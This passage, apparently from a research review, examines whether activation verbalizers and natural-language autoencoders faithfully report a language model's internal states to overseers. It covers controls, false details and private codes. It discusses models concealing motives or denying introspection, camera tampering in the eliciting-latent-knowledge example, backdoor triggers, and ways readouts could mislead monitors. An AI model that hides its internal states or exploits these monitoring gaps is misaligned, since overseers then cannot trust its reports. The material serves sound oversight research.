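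This doesn't imply that the models were hiding anything on purpose, because their developers had trained them into a habit of denial. *qwen introspection* had to work around the same habit in a small Qwen model, whose later training had taught it to deny that it could introspect. But an overseer who reads "I don't detect anything" can't tell whether the model is lying or answering out of habit, and Lindsey warns that models with better introspection might learn to report their internal states selectively. Lindsey suggests that interpretability researchers may then spend less time on mechanisms and more on building "lie detectors" for self-reports.

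### Would a separate verbalizer be more honest?

The main argument for using a separate translator is that it isn't reporting on its own behavior. The verbalizer in an NLA receives one vector from the target model, without the conversation, and its reward depends on how well that vector can be reconstructed from its text. If the vector encodes a suspicion that the target is being tested and the verbalizer leaves that out, the reconstruction gets worse and the reward falls. On this view, the target's willingness to disclose the suspicion doesn't matter, since the method doesn't involve asking the target.

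The trouble is that the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so it may inherit the target's habits, including any reluctance to mention certain things. Training on summaries changes some of those habits, and the reward then works against whatever reluctance is left. How well this works depends on how much the omitted fact contributes to the activation. In an idealised version of NLA training, with the reconstructor held fixed, the verbalizer ends up with

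p(z | h) ∝ p₀(z | h) · exp(r(z)/β),

where p₀ describes the verbalizer before reinforcement learning, and r and β are the reward and penalty strength from the previous section.

Suppose the verbalizer starts out 100 times less likely to write a description that mentions the suspicion than one that doesn't, with a β of 0.01 and a baseline error of 0.8, as in the earlier examples. If mentioning the suspicion removes 10 percent of the baseline error, the reward rises by 0.08. That multiplies the relative odds by exp(8), or about 3,000, so the description that mentions it ends up about 30 times more likely than the other. If mentioning it removes only 1 percent, the reward rises by 0.008 and the odds are multiplied by exp(0.8), or about 2.2, so the description that mentions it is still about 45 times less likely. These numbers are only illustrative, because real training rescales rewards and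 stops early, but the pattern should hold. Training for reconstruction strongly rewards mentioning things that make up a large part of the activation and barely rewards mentioning small ones, even though a small component can still determine what a model does.

A euphemism gets the same reward as a frank statement if the reconstructor, which is also a copy of the target, can recover the same activation from it.

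The auditing game gives some evidence on the other side. Its verbalizer began as a copy of a model that had learned to hide its motive, but its readouts still mentioned reward-model biases. Concealment in conversation therefore didn't carry over completely to describing activations. But the two tasks look very different, and the hiding may have been a narrow habit that the verbalizer's prompt never triggered. A target model that generally aimed to avoid detection, and could recognise what a verbalizer is for, would be a harder case. To test whether concealment carries over, researchers could train two verbalizers on the same activations, one starting from the concealing model and the other from the version before it learned to conceal, and check whether the first omits things that the second mentions.

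## Whether the text reports the target's knowledge or the translator's own

A verbalizer can mislead an overseer without hiding anything, because its text may describe something other than the target model. For example, the verbalizer that described the Kyle scenario as "constructed" is itself a version of Claude. If the activation conveyed only that an engineer was having an affair and was about to retire an AI, the verbalizer could have inferred on its own that this looked like a test. The overseer would then be reading the verbalizer's inference, which the target might never have made.

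### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a general form of this problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the predicted video looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. The researchers therefore want to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state.

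People can supply reliable answers only for cases they understand, such as obvious tampering. Two different kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. A *direct translator* reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal representation and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, and reports that. They disagree only when a person would be fooled, and the training data has no correctly labeled cases of that kind, so both get the same training score. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

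Translators trained on labels face a similar problem. The models that wrote Pan and colleagues' answers and the NLAs' starting summaries were given only text, not activations. A decoder could do well on such data by text inversion, that is, by recovering the text and answering as a reader would. Text inversion is the counterpart of the human simulator, and it gives wrong answers when the target's internal state differs from what a reader would infer from the transcript, which is when an overseer most needs the translator.

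The analogy is inexact in several ways. Christiano and colleagues look for any conceivable case in which a training method fails, so their argument shows only that training could produce the wrong reporter. Withholding the instruction's own activations, as Pan and colleagues did in part of their data, also makes the instruction's text harder to recover. After training on the summaries, an NLA is rewarded for rebuilding the activation, not for agreeing with anyone's label.

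Even that reward doesn't rule out text inversion. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's own layers, so a verbalizer that quoted the whole input would give it nearly everything it needs to recompute the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that readouts sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word. Quoting the whole input is impossible in their set-up, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and they trained on activations from longer texts. They suggest that describing the model's processing may be a better use of the limited space, but acknowledge that quotation could become dominant with enough further training.

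### What an activation can add to the transcript

An activation depends only on the text x that the model has processed so far and on the model's weights θ:

h = f(x; θ).

Anyone with the input text and the model's weights θ could calculate an activation. An overseer can therefore learn something new from an activation in only two ways. It may reflect a fact about θ that the overseer doesn't know, such as a secret the model learned in training. Or it may hold something that follows from the text but is hard to work out, such as the result of a calculation the model did without writing it down.

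Li and colleagues call information *privileged* if a model's internals reveal it and black-box methods, such as prompting the model, do not. Denamganaï requires only that the information be in the activations and not in the input. If a model is keeping a word secret but the right prompt gets the model to reveal it, the word is privileged by Denamganaï's definition but not by Li and colleagues'. An overseer who had only the original transcript would still learn something from the word.

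*Masked by Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes a public part of the activation, which any model could derive from the question, from a private part, such as whether this particular model recalled the answer. It trains a probe to predict whether a target model will answer correctly, using either the target's own activations or another model's activations on the same question. If both work equally well, the private part hasn't helped the probe.

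### The score without any activations

Pan and colleagues' decoder had beaten probes and patching on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B and added a text-only baseline, in which an ordinary copy of Llama received the source text and the question but no activations.

| Question (percent correct) | Trained decoder | Patching, any-layer rule | Text only |
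|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79 | 31 | 82 |
| Food's country of origin | 45 | 21 | 58 |
| Athlete's position | 66 | 41 | 59 |
| Athlete's sport | 84 | 73 | 76 |
| Product's maker | 67 | 32 | 67 |
| Star's constellation | 41 | 28 | 43 |
| Average | 64 | 38 | 64 |

On average, the decoder did no better with the activations than the baseline did with the text alone. Results were similar for Ministral, another open model, where the decoder scored 61 percent, patching 27 percent and the text-only baseline 68 percent.

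The tie is less exact than it looks, because the decoder did significantly better on both questions about athletes, which make up two thirds of the test items. Weighting each kind of question by its number of items puts the decoder ahead, by about 71 percent to 66 percent. This lead still isn't good evidence of privileged information, because an answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens. The decoder had learned to answer briefly, while ordinary Llama often gives long responses.

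The decoder never received the source text, so it must have got at least the name of the country or athlete from the activations. The baseline shows that a name is enough, because a model with general knowledge can supply the currency itself. A test that a reader can pass from the text alone can't show whether a translator has access to anything more.

### Turning activations back into text

Text inversion can explain these scores only if the activations contain enough of the text. Li and colleagues checked this by training models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. With the activations for every token, the reconstructions scored 95 out of 100 on a standard measure of word overlap. With only the last token's activation, the best model scored 13. It tended to recover a sentence's structure but get the names wrong, so "after moving into Pizza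 Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

They then gave the reconstructed text to ordinary Llama and asked the same factual questions. Llama averaged 64 percent with text rebuilt from all the activations, the same as the trained decoder, and about 30 percent with text rebuilt from a single activation. The single-activation score is roughly three times patching's score with both layers fixed in advance, which is the fairer comparison.

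Text inversion is therefore enough to explain the decoder's results on these questions, but the decoder may work differently, since another process could produce the same answers. To find out, researchers would need questions on which text inversion and real access to the target's knowledge give different answers.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses inversion deliberately. Its verbalizer reconstructs the source text without seeing the question, so it can't tailor the reconstruction to a likely answer. The method also works across model families, where Li and colleagues had little success. Their Ministral decoder scored between 0 and 20 percent on Llama's activations. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a small Qwen model that reconstructed text from Llama's activations scored about 0.6 overall, slightly better than Llama did on its own. This is useful evidence of how readable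 activations are, but the method is designed to reproduce text that an overseer already has.

### Two models that know different things

In their strongest test, Li and colleagues gave the target and the verbalizer conflicting knowledge. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game, and wrote 500 biographies and interviews about each. In the original version, the details fit common associations with the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In a shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. A third version replaces everything with invented words, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

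The researchers trained a separate target model on each version, but did not train the verbalizers on any of them. They then gave each target the text "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the verbalizers about that person. If the target has learned the shuffled facts, a verbalizer that reports the target's knowledge should say that Aziz is from France, while one that recovers the name and guesses from it should say Pakistan.

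| Facts the target learned | Facts the answers had to match | Country (percent correct) | Average of six details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 72 | 33 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 3 | 4 |
| Shuffled | Original | 94 | 40 |
| Invented words | Invented words | 0 | 0 |

(All scores are for the trained decoder reading Llama's activations.)

When the target had learned that Aziz was French, the decoder nearly always gave the country that his name suggests. An overseer would have read a confident, plausible statement about the target's beliefs that contradicted what the target had been taught. The 72 percent score in the first row doesn't show that the decoder had access to the target's knowledge either, because guessing from names scored even higher in the third row.

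Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch. They trained a verbalizer on facts about a larger invented world and gave it activations from ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on those facts. A verbalizer that reported only information from Llama's activations would have scored zero. The trained decoder averaged 27 percent and patching averaged 37 percent, so the correct answers must have come from the verbalizer or from lucky guesses among the ten or fewer possible answers to each question.

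These experiments show clearly that a verbalizer can substitute its own knowledge. They are weaker evidence that it ignores knowledge present in the activation, because the knowledge may not have been there. The target trained on invented words could recall between 50 and 92 percent of the facts when prompted, depending on the kind of fact. But after reading only "My name is Gravos Brixuna", with no question about his favourite drink, it may not have retrieved that fact. In the larger invented world, linear probes averaged only about 25 percent on people they hadn't trained on, which is consistent with the activations containing little of this knowledge. The verbalizer would also have to produce invented words it had never seen, such as "Zephyrball".

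Asking the target about the drink and taking the activation just before it answers would remove most of this doubt. The target should have retrieved the fact by then, but the transcript still wouldn't contain it. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with a prompt that listed a person's country and tastes and ended with "Their name is". A verbalizer that had learned different facts from the target never produced the full name, but at the last layers it got part of it right in up to 14 percent of cases. The researchers point out that this part was probably the first name, which the target was already about to write. Because they inserted each activation at the same layer it came from, the verbalizer was largely finishing the target's own computation.

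### Secrets that the transcript doesn't contain

The best reply to Li and colleagues comes from models with secrets trained into them. Oracles and NLAs sometimes named secret words that weren't in the text, which text inversion can't explain. Narrow training might leave unusually obvious traces, so Karvonen and colleagues used ordinary chat for 90 percent of the training data in two of their three kinds of secret-keeping model.

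Guessing can still inflate such results. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked how often the readouts for one model included another model's secret word. This was rare for most words, but for one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the readouts for copies with a different secret. Even if every readout for the copy whose secret was "book" included the word, it would be only 2.5 times as likely to appear there as in readouts for the other copies. A word that appears less often can be much better evidence. The NLAs that Torrielli and colleagues tested produced the right word at only a minority of tokens, but at least seven times as often as a wrong one.

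In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the shuffled-biography test, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on yes/no questions than the target models did. The researchers suggest that the oracles may reach information that the target can't easily use to answer such questions. If so, using an oracle would have an advantage over asking the target.

So translators can convey privileged information, at least about things that fine-tuning has put into a model. When a readout mentions a suspicion of being tested, it is harder to tell whether the suspicion is the target's. The target forms it by reading the transcript, and a translator with similar training could form the same suspicion from whatever it recovers of that transcript. Success with secret words shows that a translator can report what the target knows, but any given readout may still contain the translator's own inference.

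*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* gives an example of an oracle drawing on its own knowledge. Some Chinese models have learned facts about politically censored topics but refuse to discuss them or lie about them. The researchers hoped an oracle could show what a Qwen model was withholding. But the oracle was itself a fine-tuned Qwen, so it had learned the same facts, and its fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship. It revealed the censored information more readily without activations than with them.

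The same researchers tested whether oracles can tell why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning. They edited an earlier step so that the model would change course for a different reason, without changing the tokens that the oracle read. The oracle sometimes updated its answer correctly, but mostly by repeating a keyword near those tokens.

### The controls a sound test needs

Each of these alternative explanations predicts that a translator would do just as well under some changed condition, so researchers can test them one at a time.

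| Control | What the researchers change | Explanation they can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A comparable model gets the transcript instead of the activation | The answer follows from the transcript |
| No activation | The verbalizer gets only the question | The verbalizer is guessing from the question or its own knowledge |
| Unrelated activation | The activation comes from another text | The verbalizer gives this answer to nearly everything |
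| Same words, different context | The tokens are identical but the text before them differs | The verbalizer is recovering only the nearby words |
| Same text, different model | Copies with different secrets read the same text | The verbalizer is recovering the input |
| Mismatched knowledge | The target learns facts that contradict the verbalizer's | The verbalizer is reporting its own knowledge |

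The result of a text-only control depends heavily on how the comparison is set up. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked both an oracle and Qwen3-8B why Qwen was about to change course in its reasoning. With activations from the last 50 tokens, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, better than Qwen did with the full text. With only the last activation, the oracle scored 1.26. The oracle's 50-token advantage over Qwen may not come from the activations alone, because the oracle had been trained to answer questions about activations, while Qwen had no comparable training on the text.

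A fairer baseline would be a twin of the oracle that learns from the same questions but receives the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the twin performed about as well as the oracle, although they don't consider the result strong evidence. Similar performance wouldn't be surprising, because the twin has nearly the same weights as the target and so computes similar activations when it reads the same text. They argue that if twins matched oracles on every task, oracles would be no better than twins for monitoring, but would still be useful for finding out which activation contains a piece of information, or for auditing a model that differs from the oracle.

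In the unrelated-activation control, a translator's answer can change when the activation changes and still be wrong. Bauer and colleagues used a similar "swap test" as one of several rewards when they experimented with further training. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the diamond example, describe how a reporter could earn such a reward without answering correctly. It could use the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that fit what a human can see. If a question had ten equally plausible answers, this reporter would change its answer in 90 percent of swaps but be right only 10 percent of the time. Researchers therefore have to check that the answer changes to the correct one, which requires cases where they already know the correct answer.

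A verbalizer can also fail a test because the activation lacks the information needed to answer, as the biographies showed. Before attributing a failure to the verbalizer, researchers should confirm that the activation contains that information, for instance with a probe or by changing the activation and checking whether the target's answer changes.

Few published scores come with all of these controls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of NLA readouts, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another. The blackmail transcript has the same weakness. If a model that has read only the text also calls the Kyle scenario constructed, the readout could still be true, but the overseer would need other evidence that the target had drawn the same conclusion.

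## False details, and why a good reconstruction score does not rule them out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often NLA readouts are false by checking their claims about the input text, the only claims they could check. They took activations from ordinary prose, such as an article about Korean historical records, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 break each readout into claims, compare each claim with the text, and rate how specific it was. Haiku made some mistakes, so the results are approximate.

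### Themes are more reliable than details

Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* that claims about a text's theme were right 64 percent of the time. Claims that named a person, source or other entity were right 28 percent of the time, and claims about finer details, such as quotations, 24 percent.

The false claims were usually related to the text. One readout for the Korean article included the false claim that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty. The article was about records of that kind but never mentioned this one. Readers who know Korean history might find this error more convincing than readers who don't.

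Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated readouts for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. But the ten readouts aren't independent. Neighbouring activations have much in common, and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so its biases recur too. Checking for repetition would not have caught the error of the Qwen verbalizer that wrote "book" in 40 percent of its readouts for models with a different secret.

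The researchers also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results for individual texts were too noisy to use these differences to flag false claims automatically.

The share of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training while FVE, the reconstruction score, kept rising, even though true claims help the reconstruction more than false ones. Zhang and Turner trained a small NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and the share of its claims that another Claude model judged plausible fell from 21 percent after the supervised stage to 7.6 percent at the end of reinforcement learning. The two studies used different target models, judges and readout lengths, so their percentages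 aren't comparable, but better reconstruction did not bring fewer false claims in either study.

All of these rates are for claims about the input. In the Kyle readout, an overseer might reasonably trust the general suspicion more than the claim about manipulation, since the suspicion is like a theme and the manipulation claim is like a detail. But nobody has tested whether themes are also more reliable than details when the claims are about beliefs.

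### Changing a claim often costs nothing

A false claim lowers the verbalizer's reward only if it makes the reconstruction worse. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to measure how often specific claims affect the reconstruction at all. A language model replaced 1,517 claims, one at a time, with false alternatives, and Dingeto compared the reconstructions before and after each change.

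The original readouts scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the average match with an unrelated activation and 1 is a perfect match. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only about 2 percent of cases. That figure is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a related check, the score detected only 28 percent of the topics known to be in the activation. If the audit missed claims at the same rate, the true share would still be under 10 percent.

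The general subject of the readout affected the score far more. Paraphrasing a readout preserved 89 percent of its score, while blanking out its content words left 4 percent.

Many of the details may not have been in the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts from a single activation only about a third as well as they recovered the gist of the text. The verbalizer writes details anyway, probably because it learned its style from summaries written by a model that could quote the passage. The verbalizer has only one vector, so it has to make up much of what it quotes.

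Generating more readouts and choosing the best one removes few of the false claims. When a judge with access to the truth picked the best of five, the share of false claims fell only from 75 to 69 percent. Dingeto also tried two ways of training the verbalizer to write claims that the reconstruction depends on. Both raised the training reward, but the verbalizer had mostly restructured its sentences, and a separate audit found no improvement in the claims.

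### Swapping words without changing the score

Denamganaï proves a more general result, which is that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will understand the readouts correctly.

Suppose an NLA that works well describes the activation from the Kyle scenario as "The model thinks the emails are staged." Suppose we also add a program that swaps the words "staged" and "real" in everything the verbalizer writes, and another that swaps them back before the text reaches the reconstructor. The overseer sees "The model thinks the emails are real," but the reconstructor receives the original sentence and produces the same vector as before. An FVE of 0.75 would stay at 0.75, even though the overseer now believes the opposite of what the verbalizer wrote.

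The proof replaces this swap with any rule σ that turns each text into a different one and can be undone. If ĥ(z) is the reconstruction from a description z, the altered NLA shows the overseer σ(z) and reconstructs the activation as

ĥ(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = ĥ(z).

The two changes cancel out for any σ. Denamganaï also shows that giving a reader the altered text has the same effect as giving the original text to a reader who misunderstands the words in the corresponding way. The usefulness of a readout therefore depends on whether the reader and the verbalizer use words the same way, which the reconstruction score doesn't measure.

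Most words in a real NLA probably keep their ordinary meanings, because both halves start out using ordinary English and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point. But the penalty discourages a wrong word only if the starting verbalizer was less likely to use it than the right one, so it may not stop the NLA from swapping "staged" and "real". Suppose the starting verbalizer wrote the two words equally often for this activation, because the summaries it learned from gave it no reason to prefer either. With a penalty strength of 0.01, the penalty would be 0.01 × log 2, or about 0.007, whether the trained verbalizer always wrote "staged" or always wrote "real".

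The proof also doesn't show that reconstruction and usefulness are unrelated in practice. Denamganaï acknowledges that they may rise together in the NLAs that training produces, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' five tests suggest that they often do.

### An NLA that starts from false summaries

Zhang and Turner came close to building such a case. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the summaries each one started from, to test how much the readouts depend on those summaries.

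Reinforcement learning quickly removed irrelevant additions. In one version, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and in another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions. The fixed sentence disappeared completely within 100 steps. Mentions of loving Carthage fell to 9 percent of readouts after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200. Readouts in these experiments could have at most 150 tokens, so words that didn't help the reconstruction took space from words that could.

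Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write summaries that were related to the passage but untrue, then trained an NLA on them. For an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the supervised stage, the NLA trained on false summaries had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary one. By the end of reinforcement learning, the scores were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.70, but the judge found only 0.7 percent of the claims from the NLA trained on false summaries plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the ordinary NLA.

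One of the two explanations Zhang and Turner offer is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to lie, and that this may be enough for a decent reconstruction. In a side experiment, an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes that final word, reached an FVE of 0.67. This fits the earlier finding that the sentence about the current token matters most to the reconstruction.

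The other possibility is that the false statements carry information. If Claude tended to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about crafts and other details for texts about finance, the reconstructor could learn that "Portuguese fishing villages" means "craft". The false details would then help the reconstructor while misleading anyone else who read them.

### Testing for private codes

A private code is a way of using words that only the verbalizer and its reconstructor share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting readouts before the reconstructor received them. Paraphrasing, reordering the points and translating into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Translation would have broken a code that relied on exact wording, but it might not have broken one that relied on meaning, since a mention of Portuguese fishing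 villages still refers to them in French.

FVE fell much more when the researchers removed contradictory statements from the readouts or condensed the readouts to two or three sentences. They plausibly attribute this to lost information, but some of that information may have been in false statements, since at least one of two contradictory statements must be false.

Dingeto used a setting where the truth was known exactly, so codes based on meaning could be detected. A small model learned from 120,000 stories, each made by filling in the same kinds of blanks. In one story, Mia is at the forest with a compass. The NLA described Mia at the market, carrying a mirror and then painting, and still scored 0.94 on the reconstruction scale. Replacing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14. Replacing "Mia", the only true claim of the five in the readout, hardly changed it.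 The reconstruction therefore depended on three false words, including "paint", which described an activity that the model hadn't yet read about.

Such codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbalizer's output. Between 53 and 89 percent of claims in the coded blanks affected the reconstruction with the original reconstructor, but only 8 to 23 percent did with the second. True claims kept their effect.

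These were tiny models with a vocabulary of a few dozen story words, and released NLAs look better. Denamganaï had an outside model reword readouts from a released NLA, then measured how far the reconstruction moved, as a percentage of its distance from the reconstruction for an unrelated conversation. The typical rewording moved it 2 percent, while shuffling the words moved it 15 percent. But one rewording in 20 moved it more than 25 percent, even though a judge model had accepted it as equivalent, and nothing in the text showed which rewordings would do this.

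Denamganaï also cites Anurin, who gave one model's readouts to another model's reconstructor. The drop in accuracy was about the same as losing 20 to 60 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Most of the content, but not all, was evidently ordinary language that the other model's reconstructor could use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably lead an NLA to write in a code, although they haven't seen this in their runs.

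### Picking the true account from a line-up

An overseer needs text that helps them tell a true account from a false one. Denamganaï used line-ups to test whether the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B produce such text, with about 95 real chatbot conversations for each model.

For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the genre, the user's actions and the assistant's actions. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims, for example turning "reality-shifting adventure" into "time-traveling adventure". A separate judge model received the NLA's readout for one activation near the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account from among the false versions.

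The judge could sometimes guess from the wording alone, because the edits left traces. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with a readout from a different conversation. If s is the share of false accounts that the true one beats, and f is the same share with the wrong readout, then

gain = (s − f) / (1 − f).

For Qwen, s was 0.615 and f was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12 percent. A gain of zero means the readout didn't help, and a gain of 100 percent means the judge made no mistakes.

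| Who chose, and from what | Gain when false accounts describe other conversations | Gain when they differ in one or two claims | The same, with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, from the transcript | 94.7 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Judge, from the readout | 73.3 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| The NLA's own reconstructor, from the readout | 58.4 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Linear probe, from the activation | 73.6 | 17.3 | 4.9 |

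(Percentages for Qwen. Gains below 5 percent in the last column are not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

The judge could usually recognise the conversation from the readout, but could seldom tell which account of it was right. For Gemma, the judge did about twice as well on near-true accounts, with gains of 26 percent for the original wording and 25 percent for the rewording, but this was still only about a quarter of what it gained from the transcript. To confirm that the judge was using the readouts, Denamganaï planted a nonsense word in both the readout and the true account. The judge then made almost no mistakes.

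Private codes don't explain the poor results. Gemma's reconstructor could use Qwen's readouts to choose between accounts as well as Qwen's own could. On Gemma's readouts, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 points better than Qwen's with the original wording, so that pair may share some conventions. But it did 18 points worse once the true accounts were reworded, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. Other translators did no better than the NLAs overall. The judge gained 19 percent with text from an activation oracle for Gemma, and at most 7 percent with lists from the logit lens. But the oracle received only the request "Describe this text." and was used at a layer it hadn't trained on, so this was a poor test of what oracles can do.

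The transcript was bound to be the better source, because the activation is computed from it and can't contain more information about the transcript's contents. Denamganaï argues that claims about the transcript are still the easy case, and that if an NLA fails on them, its results give no evidence that it will succeed on claims nobody can check.

This is partly convincing. These claims are easy to check but may be hard to read from one activation. The probe did poorly too, which suggests that many of the details weren't there in a form it could use. Near the end of an answer, the exact kind of adventure the user asked for may have little effect on the model's next words, while a suspicion that does affect them might be more prominent. An overseer would also normally read more than one readout. So the low scores are good evidence against trusting details, but weaker evidence about what the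 model believes.

### Whether a hint changed the answer

Denamganaï's other experiment avoids this objection because it concerns the model's own processing. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions without writing any reasoning, sometimes after a hint. On one question it chose B without a hint. It switched to D when the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured D, and stayed with B when the professor favoured B, so only the first hint changed its answer. Both transcripts show a hint naming a letter and the model giving that letter, so telling the two cases apart requires the run without a hint.

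Denamganaï applied a linear probe to the activation just before the answer letter. The probe ranked a hint-driven answer above an independent one 73 percent of the time on general-knowledge questions and 72 percent of the time on questions about hazardous science. For Gemma, the figures were 87 and 76 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent in each case, so the activation contained some information about whether the hint had affected the answer.

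None of the 1,095 readouts at that token for the two models mentioned a hint. They described the question, its subject and the fact that an answer was due. In a smaller check, readouts for Qwen at the hint's last token did describe the hint, whether or not it changed the answer.

Some readers could have scored well without any evidence from inside the model. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to the right one, so a reader who knew the subject could guess which hints had changed the answer. On questions where every hint was wrong, no method that used the readouts gained more than 8 percent.

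The comparison somewhat favours the probe. Denamganaï chose the token, out of nine, where the probe worked best. The probe was also trained on labelled examples of this exact question, whereas a general description of an activation has to leave most things out. But an overseer who didn't already suspect the hint would have had no reason to train that probe, and would have learned nothing about the hint from the readouts at that token.

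Denamganaï cites a similar result by Sood, who added a sentence to readouts to see if the reconstruction score tracked whether something in the prompt had swayed the model. Sood concluded that NLA readouts can describe an influence but don't indicate whether it changed the outcome.

Readouts seem to do better at naming an intermediate step. Blank and colleagues, whose work Denamganaï also describes, tested translators on Qwen3.6-27B with prompts such as one asking for the chemical symbol of the element with atomic number 26. The model presumably reaches "Fe" by way of "iron", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. NLAs recovered much of this hidden content. But nearly every readout also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted, so Blank and colleagues put little trust in claims they couldn't check.

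That may be too pessimistic about the readouts as a whole. Denamganaï points out that a readout with several false claims can still help an overseer if its true claims are the ones that matter to the decision. But the overseer can't tell from the text which claims are true. A language model that had read only the prompt also did well on these tasks, because the researchers had chosen many of the intermediate steps by working them out from the prompt.

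### Training the target model to be readable

If the details are often missing from the activation, improving the verbalizer can only do so much. Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. During its training, small linear classifiers read its activations and have to identify certain chosen facts. The target model is trained to minimise

L = L(text) + w · L(facts),

where L(text) is the usual error in predicting the next token, L(facts) is the classifiers' error, and w sets how much the facts count. The model therefore has a reason to keep those facts in its activations in a form that a simple probe can read.

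In the story experiment, this worked almost perfectly. New probes read the chosen facts without error, a newly trained NLA reported them correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared.

The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 common words, and the classifiers had to detect which of them had occurred recently. When a new NLA stated that a word was in the text, it was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a model without the extra training. It also recovered 29 percent of the words that were there, up from 7 percent. Even so, more than half of the words it stated were false. A probe that recovered the same share of words was right about 80 percent of the time. Larger reconstructors, a direct reward for truth and several other changes didn't make the NLA as accurate as the probe.

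Dingeto therefore treats the probe as the reliable part and uses it to check the text. The probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones 96 percent of the time, up from 82 percent without the extra training. Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in a readout with a false one, choosing the false word that lowers the reconstruction score least. This choice avoided about 87 percent of the drop in score that a random false word would cause, so the score was of little use for detecting the substitution. The probe still separated true words from these false ones 95 percent of the time, while a probe on the model without the extra training did no better than chance.

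For 64 words, the extra training raised the model's prediction error by 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. An increase of that size means the model gives the correct next token about 1 percent less probability on average. For 512 words, the error rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats (13 to 18 percent less probability), an increase few developers would accept.

Most of the protection also disappeared after 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, though using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. The protection covers only the words the developer chose. On other words, the probe did no better than a probe on an ordinary model.

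More basically, the classifiers need correct answers to learn from. Such answers are easy to produce for words in a text, but an overseer can already find those words in the transcript. Nobody has a reliable set of labels for "the model suspects a test", and labels based on what a human would infer could teach the model to store that inference instead of its own belief. Even an accurately stored fact may not influence the model. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen words, the model's behaviour barely changed.

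Denamganaï suggests changing the NLA's reward instead, so that the verbalizer scores higher when its text helps a reader reject false accounts that are close to the truth. This would reward the distinctions an overseer needs without changing the target model. It would still require accounts already known to be true or false, and nobody has tried it yet.

### Information that may not fit into words

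Some of what an activation contains may have no natural description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger in the input sets off. A model with a backdoor may be unable to state its trigger, even when tools that work directly on the activations can detect it. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of that model might have the same limitation.

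If J-space is the reportable part of Claude's activity, as Dehaene and Naccache describe it, Claude must also have activity it can't report. The line widths that the J-lens missed may be an example, although an NLA, which can write whole sentences, might be able to describe them.

A readout of several hundred tokens could in principle contain a long list of numbers, and a reconstructor could learn to use them, but a human reader would learn nothing from them. If an important part of an activation matches no ordinary concept, training for reconstruction may even lead the translator to develop a private code, because giving a word a new meaning would increase the reward when no existing word does.

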